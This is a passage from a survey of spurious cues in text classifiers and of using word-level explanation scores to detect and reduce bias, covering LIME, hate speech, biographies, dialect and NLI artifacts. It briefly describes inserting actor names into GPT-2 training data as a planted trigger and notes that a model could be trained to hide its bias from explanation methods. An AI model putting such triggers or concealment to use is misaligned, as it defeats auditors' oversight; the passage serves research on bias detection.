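Researchers have also used word-level rationales on classifiers whose cues came from ordinary data. They found cues such as message headers and an author's dialect, and in sentence-pair data like MNLI, negation and words that the two sentences share. Because a rationale can wrongly suggest a spurious cue, the convincing cases also include a test that does not depend on the rationale, such as running the classifier on new texts where the cue is absent or misleading.

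### Header words in newsgroup posts

The best-known case is from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. It describes a support vector machine trained to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity.

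Word counts explained the scores. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. With equal numbers of posts from each group, a rule based only on this word would have been right about 72% of the time. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

The researchers also tested the classifier on a separate set of 819 webpages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. It labeled 57.3% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the suspect words by hand, got 69.0%. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original scored higher, at 94.0% against 88.6%, so a developer who relied on that standard test would have picked the worse classifier. The cleaned version's 11.7-point lead on the same webpages is good evidence that the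 suspect words hurt the original's accuracy there. The original's drop to 57.3% would not show this on its own, because webpages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways.

Other types of classifier used the same cue. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, that was 92.4% accurate on this task. In one post, LIME gave "Posting" a score of 0.15, meaning that removing the word would lower the estimated probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43.

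### Names in film reviews

Names such as "Spielberg" and "Seagal" had large coefficients in the word-count classifier that Wang and Culotta trained on film reviews. To test whether such a word matters, they searched the data for a different word in the most similar context. A positive sentence with the phrase "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "kevin" in the same place, so the name apparently made no difference. By contrast, a positive sentence with the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing".

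Removing the spurious words from the classifier raised performance by up to 20% on reviews where these words had been misleading, such as negative reviews mentioning Spielberg, but lowered it by about 20% on reviews where they had pointed to the right label. Combined performance on the two groups fell because there were more reviews of the second kind.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied how a language model processes such a name. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 short review excerpts, after inserting a "good" actor's name into some positive reviews and a "bad" actor's name into some negative ones. The names appeared in 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the training set. The model's accuracy was 77% on test reviews with their original names, but a misleading name lowered it by 33 points on average. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews containing the "bad" actor's name, and from 70% to 33% on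 negative reviews containing the "good" actor's name. When the researchers put the names into 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To trace the effect, the researchers ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and recorded how much the prediction changed. The second attention head in layer 11 had the largest effect, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller ones. Earlier layers retrieve information associated with the name, and these heads copy it to the position where the model produces its label. In positive reviews, copying only the activity along this route reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss.

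Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only actor names, and they warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

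### Names of groups in hate speech

A classifier of film reviews can safely ignore the director's name, but a hate speech classifier may need to use the identity of the group a sentence is about. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied this problem using posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts (2,027 hateful) and tested it on another 1,586 (372 hateful).

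They started with a word-count classifier. From its most heavily weighted words they picked 25 that identify groups or relate to them, including "muslim", "black", "women" and "homosexual". BERT has no such coefficients, so they used sampling and occlusion to score its words:

score of word w = average over sampled contexts of [ s(text) − s(text with w masked) ]

The quantity s is BERT's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". To score a word w, Kennedy and colleagues used a separate language model to generate 20 versions of the text, with different words around w and the rest unchanged. They computed s for each version with w present and with w masked, and the word's score is the average drop in s. For example, with three versions, if masking "black" lowers s by 2.0, 1.4 and 2.6, its score is 2.0.

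They then averaged each word's score over the Gab test set. Slurs scored highest, but the top 20 words also included "jews", "mosques", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". BERT was treating the mere mention of these groups and religions as evidence of hate. The list also contains "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous". BERT splits rare words into pieces, and these three probably share their first piece with a racial slur. If so, that piece is another spurious cue, which a list of identity terms would not include.

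To test whether the identity terms caused errors, Kennedy and colleagues assembled 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 terms in balanced numbers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every flag would be a false positive. BERT flagged 22.2% of the articles. It misclassified as hate speech a sentence saying that, for many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is "black against black".

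The news test is easy to pass in a useless way, because a classifier that never flags anything would score 100%. It has to be read together with performance on Gab. Kennedy and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

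The simplest repair is to delete the 25 terms from all texts, in training and in testing. The alternative that Kennedy and colleagues proposed keeps the terms but penalises the model during training whenever one of them has a score far from zero:

training loss = classification error + α × (sum of the squared scores of the listed terms in the text)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. These are the averages over ten training runs, in percent:

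| Version of BERT | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The weak penalty improved both F1 and news accuracy, but the classifier still flagged 16.8% of the articles. The strong penalty cut this to 9.9%, less than half the original rate, but lowered F1 by 1.2 points compared with plain BERT. Deleting the terms worked about as well on the news articles, but the classifier then found about 35 fewer of the 372 hateful posts than it did with the strong penalty. This is probably because the penalty targets only a term's average contribution across contexts. The model can still use "muslim" when it appears next to a dehumanising phrase, whereas deletion removes the information about whom the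 phrase describes.

The strong penalty also lowered precision on Gab itself, where the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 143 harmless posts, compared with 107 for plain BERT. It wrongly flagged less newspaper text but more of the kind of text it was trained on, so the best setting depends on where the classifier will be used. The differences in F1 between plain BERT and the two penalised versions are small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.1 points), but the 12-point gain on news is harder to attribute to chance.

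The average word scores changed at least partly as intended. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking and "jews" fell 773, while "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" entered the top 20. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" rising 5,606 places. These three words are no better evidence of hate than "muslim" was, and some of them may be new spurious cues.

### What later work found about this repair

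Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran Kennedy and colleagues' experiments with the original code and got lower figures. On Gab, the weak penalty improved on plain BERT, as in the original results, raising F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and news accuracy from 70.5% to 74.6%. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had found that the strong penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, but in the rerun it lowered accuracy slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

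A more basic weakness is that the penalty depends on a list of terms. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested the penalty on English tweets labeled for misogyny. To measure bias, they used template sentences containing words for women and calculated the chance that a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one with the same term. This was 71.0% for plain BERT and 78.1% with the penalty, but only 68.6% when some terms were missing from the list, which is worse than plain BERT. Even with the full list, F1 on real tweets fell from 70.2 to 60.5.

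Their alternative needs no list. It rewards the model during training for spreading each word's attention over many other words, as measured by entropy:

attention entropy of a word = − Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

aⱼ is the share of the word's attention that goes to word j. The entropy is low if a few words get nearly all of it. With this reward, the bias measure rose to 80.1% and F1 on real tweets was 70.8, about the same as for plain BERT. The words with the lowest entropy also give a developer a list of possible spurious cues. More recently, Wang and colleagues found that using explanations as a training signal can reduce bias in hate speech detection while largely preserving performance, so the general approach has held up better than the original word list.

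Dedicated hate speech detectors are still often oversensitive to group names. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several of them on texts written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, so about 85% of its flags were false.

The evidence is less clear for language models prompted to classify text. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people were on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero, although the gaps in missed hate speech remained. A high error rate for one group is therefore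 weak evidence that the group's name is the cue.

### Charged words in news sentences

Spurious cues are harder to identify when the highlighted words are partly legitimate evidence. In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) examined a RoBERTa model trained on expert-labeled sentences to detect biased wording in the news. A version of the model reached an F1 of 0.82. They ran LIME on the biased sentences, kept the five highest-scoring words in each, and averaged the scores for each word. Rare, emotionally charged words such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness" ranked highest in the resulting list of 4,237 words.

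Wessel and Horych call this result only suggestive, with good reason. The words with the highest scores occurred only once in the data. An average based on one occurrence varies more than an average based on many, so rare words would tend to rank highest anyway. LIME also used only 100 altered copies of each sentence, and Bastings and colleagues found it much less precise with 100 copies than with 1,000. Finally, a word like "heartlessness" is a fair reason to call a sentence biased, unless the journalist is quoting someone.

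The model labeled 82% of biased statements and 92% of neutral ones correctly. When the researchers embedded the biased statements in neutral sentences as quotations, for example by attributing them to critics, accuracy fell to 48%. The model evidently relied on the charged words and gave little weight to who was speaking.

The model also reacted to names. It labelled "Donald Trump" alone as "biased" with a confidence of 0.53 and "Hillary Clinton" alone as "not biased" with a confidence of 0.81. Removing all names of people, places and organisations from the test sentences lowered F1 only from 0.82 to 0.79, so names were a minor cue overall.

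Prompted language models can also misclassify statements that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, MiniMax got 27 of 173 such statements wrong, an accuracy of 84%. Its written rationales acknowledged the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the speaker.

### Gendered words in biographies

Deleting a known cue may lead a classifier to rely on proxies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies and trained three classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. The first used word counts, the second averaged word embeddings, and the third was a neural network with attention weights.

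The word-count classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so using it for recruiting would have further reduced women's share. To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles, such as "she" for "he" and "Mrs" for "Mr". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the word-count classifier, 12.2% with the word-embedding classifier and 4.6% with the neural network.

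They then deleted names, pronouns and titles and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, and the gender gaps shrank but did not disappear. In the neural network, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a second network to predict a person's gender from biographies stripped of pronouns. Across several runs, its highest attention weights were on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The network that predicted occupation also gave "women" larger weights when pronouns were removed, and this held for every occupation.

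Attention weights are weak evidence on their own, and the researchers point out that the network attended to "women" even for occupations with little or no gender gap. The independent evidence is that gender could still be predicted with 65.5% accuracy from word counts and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the information was available, but showing that "women" or "husband" changed any particular label would require editing those words. Later researchers used the same biographies to study how people respond to explanations.

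Removing pronouns only from the training data may not stop a classifier from attending to them. When the network trained without pronouns later received biographies that contained them, it gave "she" even more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. This was possible because its word embeddings came from a much larger collection of text and already encoded what "she" means.

### The style of an author's group

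The dialect cues that Liu and colleagues studied in *The Authors Matter* are harder for an attentive reader to spot than "husband" in the biographies. Their sentiment classifier was a small neural network trained on data in which most happy tweets came from white authors, and its accuracy was 61.4%.

For the rationale, the researchers trained another network to give every word a share of the total importance, choosing shares that preserved as much information as possible about the classifier's label. In the message that the classifier wrongly labeled negative, the highlighted words included "Yup" and "goin". The researchers then built a second classifier to predict the author's race, computed its importance shares the same way, and compared the two sets. The more they skewed the data, the more the words important for predicting sentiment overlapped with those important for predicting race,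 and the more the rate of positive predictions differed between the groups.

The overlap may have arisen because the sentiment classifier used dialect, or because the race classifier used sentiment, since happy words also predict a white author in skewed data. The sentiment classifier's much higher error rate on happy tweets by Black authors supports the first explanation.

The repair adds a layer that reweights the words before classification. The layer learns weights that help the main classifier predict sentiment and prevent a second classifier from predicting race. The gap in missed happy tweets fell from 41 points to 5, and accuracy rose slightly to 63.6%. On a set of tweets labeled for hate speech, however, the false-positive gap fell only from 79 points to 76. The method also requires the group of every author in the training data, which a platform may not know or be allowed to record.

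### Recognising that a word is irrelevant

In all these cases the rationale listed words, and a person had to decide which were spurious. This is easy for message headers. In a follow-up experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, people with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words for deletion. They removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of those were chosen by at least half of the participants. The retrained classifiers did better on the religious webpages.

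Even experts can mistake a spurious cue for a relevant word. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, the top words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Netcom was an internet provider and Sternlight is a surname, so both words more likely reflect who was posting than what the post was about. The paper nevertheless treats all three words as relevant and says they make the model look credible.

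Names of groups are fairly easy to recognise because auditors already have lists of them. Proxies are harder, partly because the same word can be a proxy in one text and good evidence in another. "Women" in a biography may reveal the person's gender, or it may describe a doctor's specialty. A reader who sees "goin" highlighted may take it for a typing error unless they know enough about dialect to suspect racial bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with gender that deleting every possible proxy would not have been feasible.

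## Using scores on identity terms to flag biased predictions

Auditors already have lists of identity terms, so software can check the scores on those words without anyone reading each rationale. A high score on "Muslim" is meant to flag a prediction that would have been different for the same comment about Christians. For a long time there was little evidence on whether this works. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched an archive of language-processing papers and found only a handful that applied explanation methods to social bias. All but one of these showed word scores for just a few examples. Wang and colleagues have since tested the idea on thousands of predictions by hate speech classifiers, measuring the bias in each prediction by how much its probability changes when one identity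 is swapped for another.

### The comments, the classifiers and the score

The comments came from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and the study covered race (Black or white), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Wang and colleagues kept only comments that mentioned a single group within a category, so that each had clear counterparts about the other groups. They trained BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on up to 8,000 comments per category. They also prompted three language models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to judge whether a comment was toxic, answering yes or no. They tested both these default classifiers and versions designed to be less biased, such as a BERT model trained on equal numbers of comments about each group, or a Qwen model also instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

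The 16 explanation variants came from 11 methods. Four methods had both a mean and an L2 norm version: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. The researchers used occlusion scores both with and without their sign. The other six methods were raw attention, two ways of combining attention across layers, Kernel SHAP, and two methods that each suit only one type of model (DecompX for BERT and RoBERTa, Progressive Inference for the prompted models).

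Since a comment can contain several identity terms, Wang and colleagues used the one with the largest absolute score:

reliance on identity terms = aⱼ, where j is the identity term with the largest |aⱼ|

If "she" scores −0.20 and "women" scores 0.05, the reliance is −0.20. The researchers then calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each combination of group and predicted label, such as "toxic" predictions on comments about Black people, and averaged the absolute values. This favors signed methods, because a method whose scores rose with unfairness for one group and fell with it for another would still get a high average, although an auditor would not know whether a higher score meant more unfairness or less.

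To see what the scores have to predict, suppose a comment about Muslims has a toxicity probability of 0.80, the version about Christians 0.35 and the version about Jews 0.45. Then:

individual unfairness = | 0.80 − (0.35 + 0.45) / 2 | = 0.40

This is 40 in percentage points, the unit Wang and colleagues use for their averages. The default BERT model averaged only 3.17 on race, so most of its predictions changed little. The result also depends on which version someone posted. If the original had been about Christians, the model would have predicted "harmless" with a probability of 0.65, against 0.20 and 0.55 for the swapped versions, and the unfairness would have been about 0.28. If the original had been about Jews, the unfairness would have been about 0.13.

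### Which scores matched the unfairness

The table gives most of the variants' correlations for race in Civil Comments. It also shows comprehensiveness, one of the measures of faithfulness that Dhaini and colleagues used (higher is better).

| Method | BERT: correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
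| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
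| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and scores based on the L2 norm did best on Qwen3-4B. Attention was nearly as good as occlusion on BERT but weak on Qwen3-4B. Scores based on the mean did worse than those based on the L2 norm for every method with both versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the sign of each word's contribution right, which the L2 norm avoids. The same broad pattern appeared on Jigsaw, on 1,000 tweets labeled for sentiment, and in two language models whose developers had not aligned them with human values.

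Even the best correlations leave most of the variation in unfairness unexplained, since a correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of it and 0.32 for only about 10%. On a prompted model, a high score on an identity term is a reason to test the comment further, but many of the flagged predictions are likely to be fair.

Faithfulness tests did not help predict which method would work. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but a much lower correlation than attention. On Qwen3-4B, the mean version of integrated gradients beat the L2 version on comprehensiveness, yet its correlation was close to zero. Wang and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is how closely the highest-scoring words alone reproduce the prediction, and found no clear link either. They give two reasons. Faithfulness tests use the scores of all the words in a text, while the bias check uses only those of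 the identity terms. Faithfulness tests also mask words, while individual unfairness depends on replacing them. A developer who picks a method for its faithfulness results could therefore choose one that detects bias poorly.

### Agreement that comes from the arithmetic

Occlusion and identity swaps disturb the same words, so they are bound to agree to some extent. Take a comment with one identity term and call its probability m once that term is masked. The occlusion score of any term in that position is the probability with the term minus m. When one score is subtracted from another, m cancels out:

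individual unfairness = | occlusion score of the original term − average occlusion score of the replacement terms |

If masking "Muslim" in the example leaves a probability of 0.50, then "Muslim" scores 0.30, "Christian" −0.15 and "Jewish" −0.05. The average for the two replacements is −0.10, and 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, as before. The occlusion score is thus one of the two terms in the measure it is supposed to predict, so the 0.62 and 0.66 on BERT are less impressive than they look.

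Occlusion ignores the effect of the replacement terms, so its scores can overstate or understate unfairness. If a classifier raises the toxicity probability from 0.20 to 0.80 when a comment mentions any religious group, occlusion gives "Muslim" a score of 0.60, but the unfairness is zero because swapping the groups changes nothing. If a comment instead scores 0.78 with the term masked, 0.80 with "Muslim", and 0.35 with "Christian" or "Jewish", occlusion gives "Muslim" a score of only 0.02, although the unfairness is 0.45.

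Gradient scores have no such direct link to the swap, so their correlations are better evidence that word scores contain information about bias. But gradient and unfairness could also rise together simply because the classifier is unsure about some comments. If the researchers took gradients of the probability, as their formulas suggest, the gradients would shrink as the classifier became more certain, and an identity swap is also less likely to move a very confident prediction. Flagging the predictions closest to 50% would be an easy baseline, and without it one can't tell how much the identity term itself contributes.

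### Choosing the fairest classifier

A developer with several candidate classifiers might hope to choose the one with the lowest scores on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted model. They ranked the versions by their average absolute scores on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with one based on average individual unfairness on the test comments.

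Some methods did well in particular cases, but none consistently matched swapping the terms in the validation comments and measuring unfairness directly. For the prompted models in the main experiment, the direct measure ranked the versions perfectly, though there were only four to rank. It was also better at picking out the single fairest version. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased changes how a method distributes its scores, which makes scores hard to compare between models even when they are informative within one model.

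Neither approach's rankings predicted the gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives or false negatives better than chance. A developer who cares about those gaps may need a much larger labeled sample, since a few hundred comments contain only a small number of errors for each group.

A study of legal classifiers also found that rationales can change while bias stays the same. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a version of BERT for legal text to predict which human rights violations applicants alleged in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent a group is. The average difference in positive predictions between cases that mentioned ethnic minorities and those that did not fell only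 from 11.9 to 11.7 percentage points. But the SHAP rationales became less faithful in all five training runs. Keeping only the 5% of words that SHAP ranked highest shifted the prediction by 17.0 points on average, up from 12.8 without the penalty. A control penalty built on randomly paired words had much the same effect.

El Kacemi and colleagues measured the quality of the rationales, not scores on identity terms, so this is a parallel case rather than a direct replication. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, had already reported that the two properties were unrelated in biographies and in cases from the same court.

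### Penalising the scores during training

Word scores were more useful as a training signal. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of training penalty as Kennedy and colleagues, but applied it to the model's average reliance on the identity terms in a text. They tried several penalty strengths for each explanation method and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. The gap in false negatives fell substantially for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, the accuracy gap fell for gender, and all three group gaps fell for religion. Most methods reduced accuracy only slightly. Attention and the L2 version of gradient times input gave the most dependable results across models and datasets.

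The results for integrated gradients on race show that these gains can come with losses. With either version of the penalty, the gap in false negatives (toxic comments the classifier missed) fell from 8.85 percentage points to less than 3.5, and individual unfairness fell from 3.64 to about 3. However, the gap in false positives (harmless comments it flagged as toxic) rose from 1.04 to more than 3. The researchers also selected a separate model for each measure, so a developer who can deploy only one may not get all the reported improvements.

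If the only aim is to reduce individual unfairness, training on swapped examples works better than the penalties. On race, it lowered BERT's average to 0.55, compared with 1.47 for the best penalty based on gradient times input. Combining the two methods lowered the average to 0.001, but Wang and colleagues call the combined experiments preliminary and report only individual unfairness for them. A classifier that ignored every race word would also score near zero but could still treat dialects differently. Training on swapped examples also widened BERT's group gaps for race.

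Garg and colleagues proposed a training penalty that discourages a classifier from changing its score when the group named in a comment is swapped for another. The penalty adds λ × |g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss, where g(x) is the raw score for the original comment and g(x′) is the raw score for the swapped version. It requires no explanation method. The penalty reduced unfairness under swaps without harming overall performance, though its effects on group fairness varied.

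### Looking for bias after the repair

If a model is penalised for high scores on identity terms during training, it may learn to keep those scores low while still treating groups differently, so a low score would no longer be reassuring. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties to reduce individual unfairness on race.

Occlusion and most of the L2 scores detected bias about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention became much less informative, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Integrated gradients also got worse after training with gradient-based penalties. Checking a model with a different method from the one used to train it is a sensible precaution.

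Developers can deliberately train a model to conceal its bias from these methods, though nobody in this experiment was trying to do so. An outside auditor who has reason to distrust a vendor should therefore rely on how the classifier's predictions change when the text is changed.

### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be simpler than computing word scores. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. They asked both Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes or biases had influenced Qwen3-4B's answers. In a second test, they had each model pick the five words that had most influenced the decision, and counted the prediction as biased if any was an identity term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient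 scores on identity terms.

| How the predictions were flagged | Number flagged | Average unfairness of flagged predictions | Average unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| L2 gradient score, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

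Qwen3-4B's direct answers were misleading, because the 86 predictions it called biased hardly changed under a swap, while the others changed by 2.59 points on average. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 399 predictions it flagged accounted for only about 17% of the total unfairness. The half flagged by gradient scores accounted for about 98%, and their average unfairness was higher than that of GPT-OSS-120B's flagged predictions, even though there were five times as many. Asking for ten words instead of five made both models worse at distinguishing biased predictions from the rest.

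The gradient flag still correlates only weakly with unfairness, at 0.194, compared with 0.104 for the best language-model judgment. The comparison also somewhat favors the gradient, which comes from inside the classifier, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had to infer from the text why a different model had chosen a label. A judge may also take "influenced by stereotypes" to mean something other than a change in probability under a swap. Both judges are 2025 models, and a stronger one might do better.

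### What human auditors made of the scores

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study with human annotators. They selected 48 comments related to race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. The annotators first decided for themselves whether a comment was toxic. They then saw three rationales for the classifier's prediction, either all signed or all unsigned. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on how interpretable it was and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

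Annotators' bias ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, 0.40 with attention, 0.34 with signed occlusion, 0.25 with Kernel SHAP and 0.12 with the L2 version of gradient times input. Yet they rated that last method the easiest to interpret and attention the hardest. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned scores helped them more because they were less noisy.

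With 48 comments, these differences are uncertain. A correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.61, which covers most of the other results. The study also had no condition in which people rated bias without seeing a rationale. Annotators may have guessed from the comment alone that a sentence about Black people was likely to get a biased prediction, so the correlations don't show how much the scores helped them.

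### When to swap the term and when to use a score

Anyone who can compute these scores on a listed identity term can usually also swap the term and measure the change in probability directly, which is often faster. On Qwen3-4B, a gradient rationale took 0.24 seconds per comment and occluding every word took 4.2 seconds. Extracting attention weights took 0.11 seconds and requires little more than running the model once, so a single swap should take about as long. One swap per comment is enough for race and gender, with two groups each.

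Swapping identity terms takes longer when there are more groups, but computing a gradient does not. With the 50 identity terms that Garg and colleagues used, trying every alternative in one comment would take 49 extra runs, or about five seconds at that speed. An auditor could score all the comments first and then run swaps only on the highest-scoring half. In the Qwen3-4B test, this would have missed about 2% of the total unfairness. That figure comes from one model and one category, so the auditor would need to check it on a sample.

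Gradient scores can also help where a swap produces a strange sentence, because they don't need a second sentence. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing only the group name in the first gives "Jews go to church", and the odd combination could cause a change in the prediction.

Some auditors want to know whether a classifier used a group's name at all. Balkır and colleagues distinguish fair outcomes from a fair decision process. For a résumé screener, a fair process could mean relying only on features related to skill. A hypothetical classifier that reacts equally to every religious group would pass a test that swaps one group's name for another, but scores on those names would show that religion affected its decisions.

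Both methods depend on the list of identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested a shorter list for gender, computing reliance from five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") while still measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. Detection worked almost as well, and the training penalty was only slightly less effective. This is encouraging for gender, but pronouns are unusually common, and no similarly short list works for race or religion.

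A longer list would still miss proxies. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* illustrates this with the sentence "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". In its example, a model trained not to rely on "Muslim" still labels the sentence as hate speech because it gives too much weight to "quran". The paper's remedy is to train a second model to predict the group and then measure how much the two models' most-attended words overlap. This resembles Liu and colleagues' comparison for dialect, and it needs texts labeled by group. A simpler option is to read the whole rationale, since "quran" can get a high score even if it is not on the list.

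## Checking a suspected cue by editing the text

A high score on a word like "quran", or a correlation between the word and a label in the training data, is reason to suspect that the model relies on the word, but it may not. A counterfactual edit tests this more directly. The auditor removes the word without changing the correct label and checks whether the model's output changes.

### Cues in the data that a model may ignore

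The difference between a cue that is present in the data and one that a classifier uses is best documented for natural language inference, the task behind MNLI. Each pair of a premise and a hypothesis has one of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. Crowd workers created the data by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label.

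*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows that the workers' habits left clues to the label. They often used words like "nobody" or "never" in contradictions, and often wrote entailments by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a more general one such as "animal". A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labeled 67% of pairs correctly in SNLI, an older dataset based on photo captions, and about 53% in MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct about 35% of the time.

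Data written by language models contain such clues too, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that most strongly indicated contradiction to a model given only the hypothesis were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that ordinary inference models, which see both sentences, rely heavily on these artifacts. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Reliance on artifacts would produce this gap, but the gap would also appear if the pairs the classifier got wrong were harder for other reasons.

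Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited examples to test whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose examples likely to contain artifacts and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same label before and after the edit. A RoBERTa model gave the new correct label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, so it usually did take the premise into account. Its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment.

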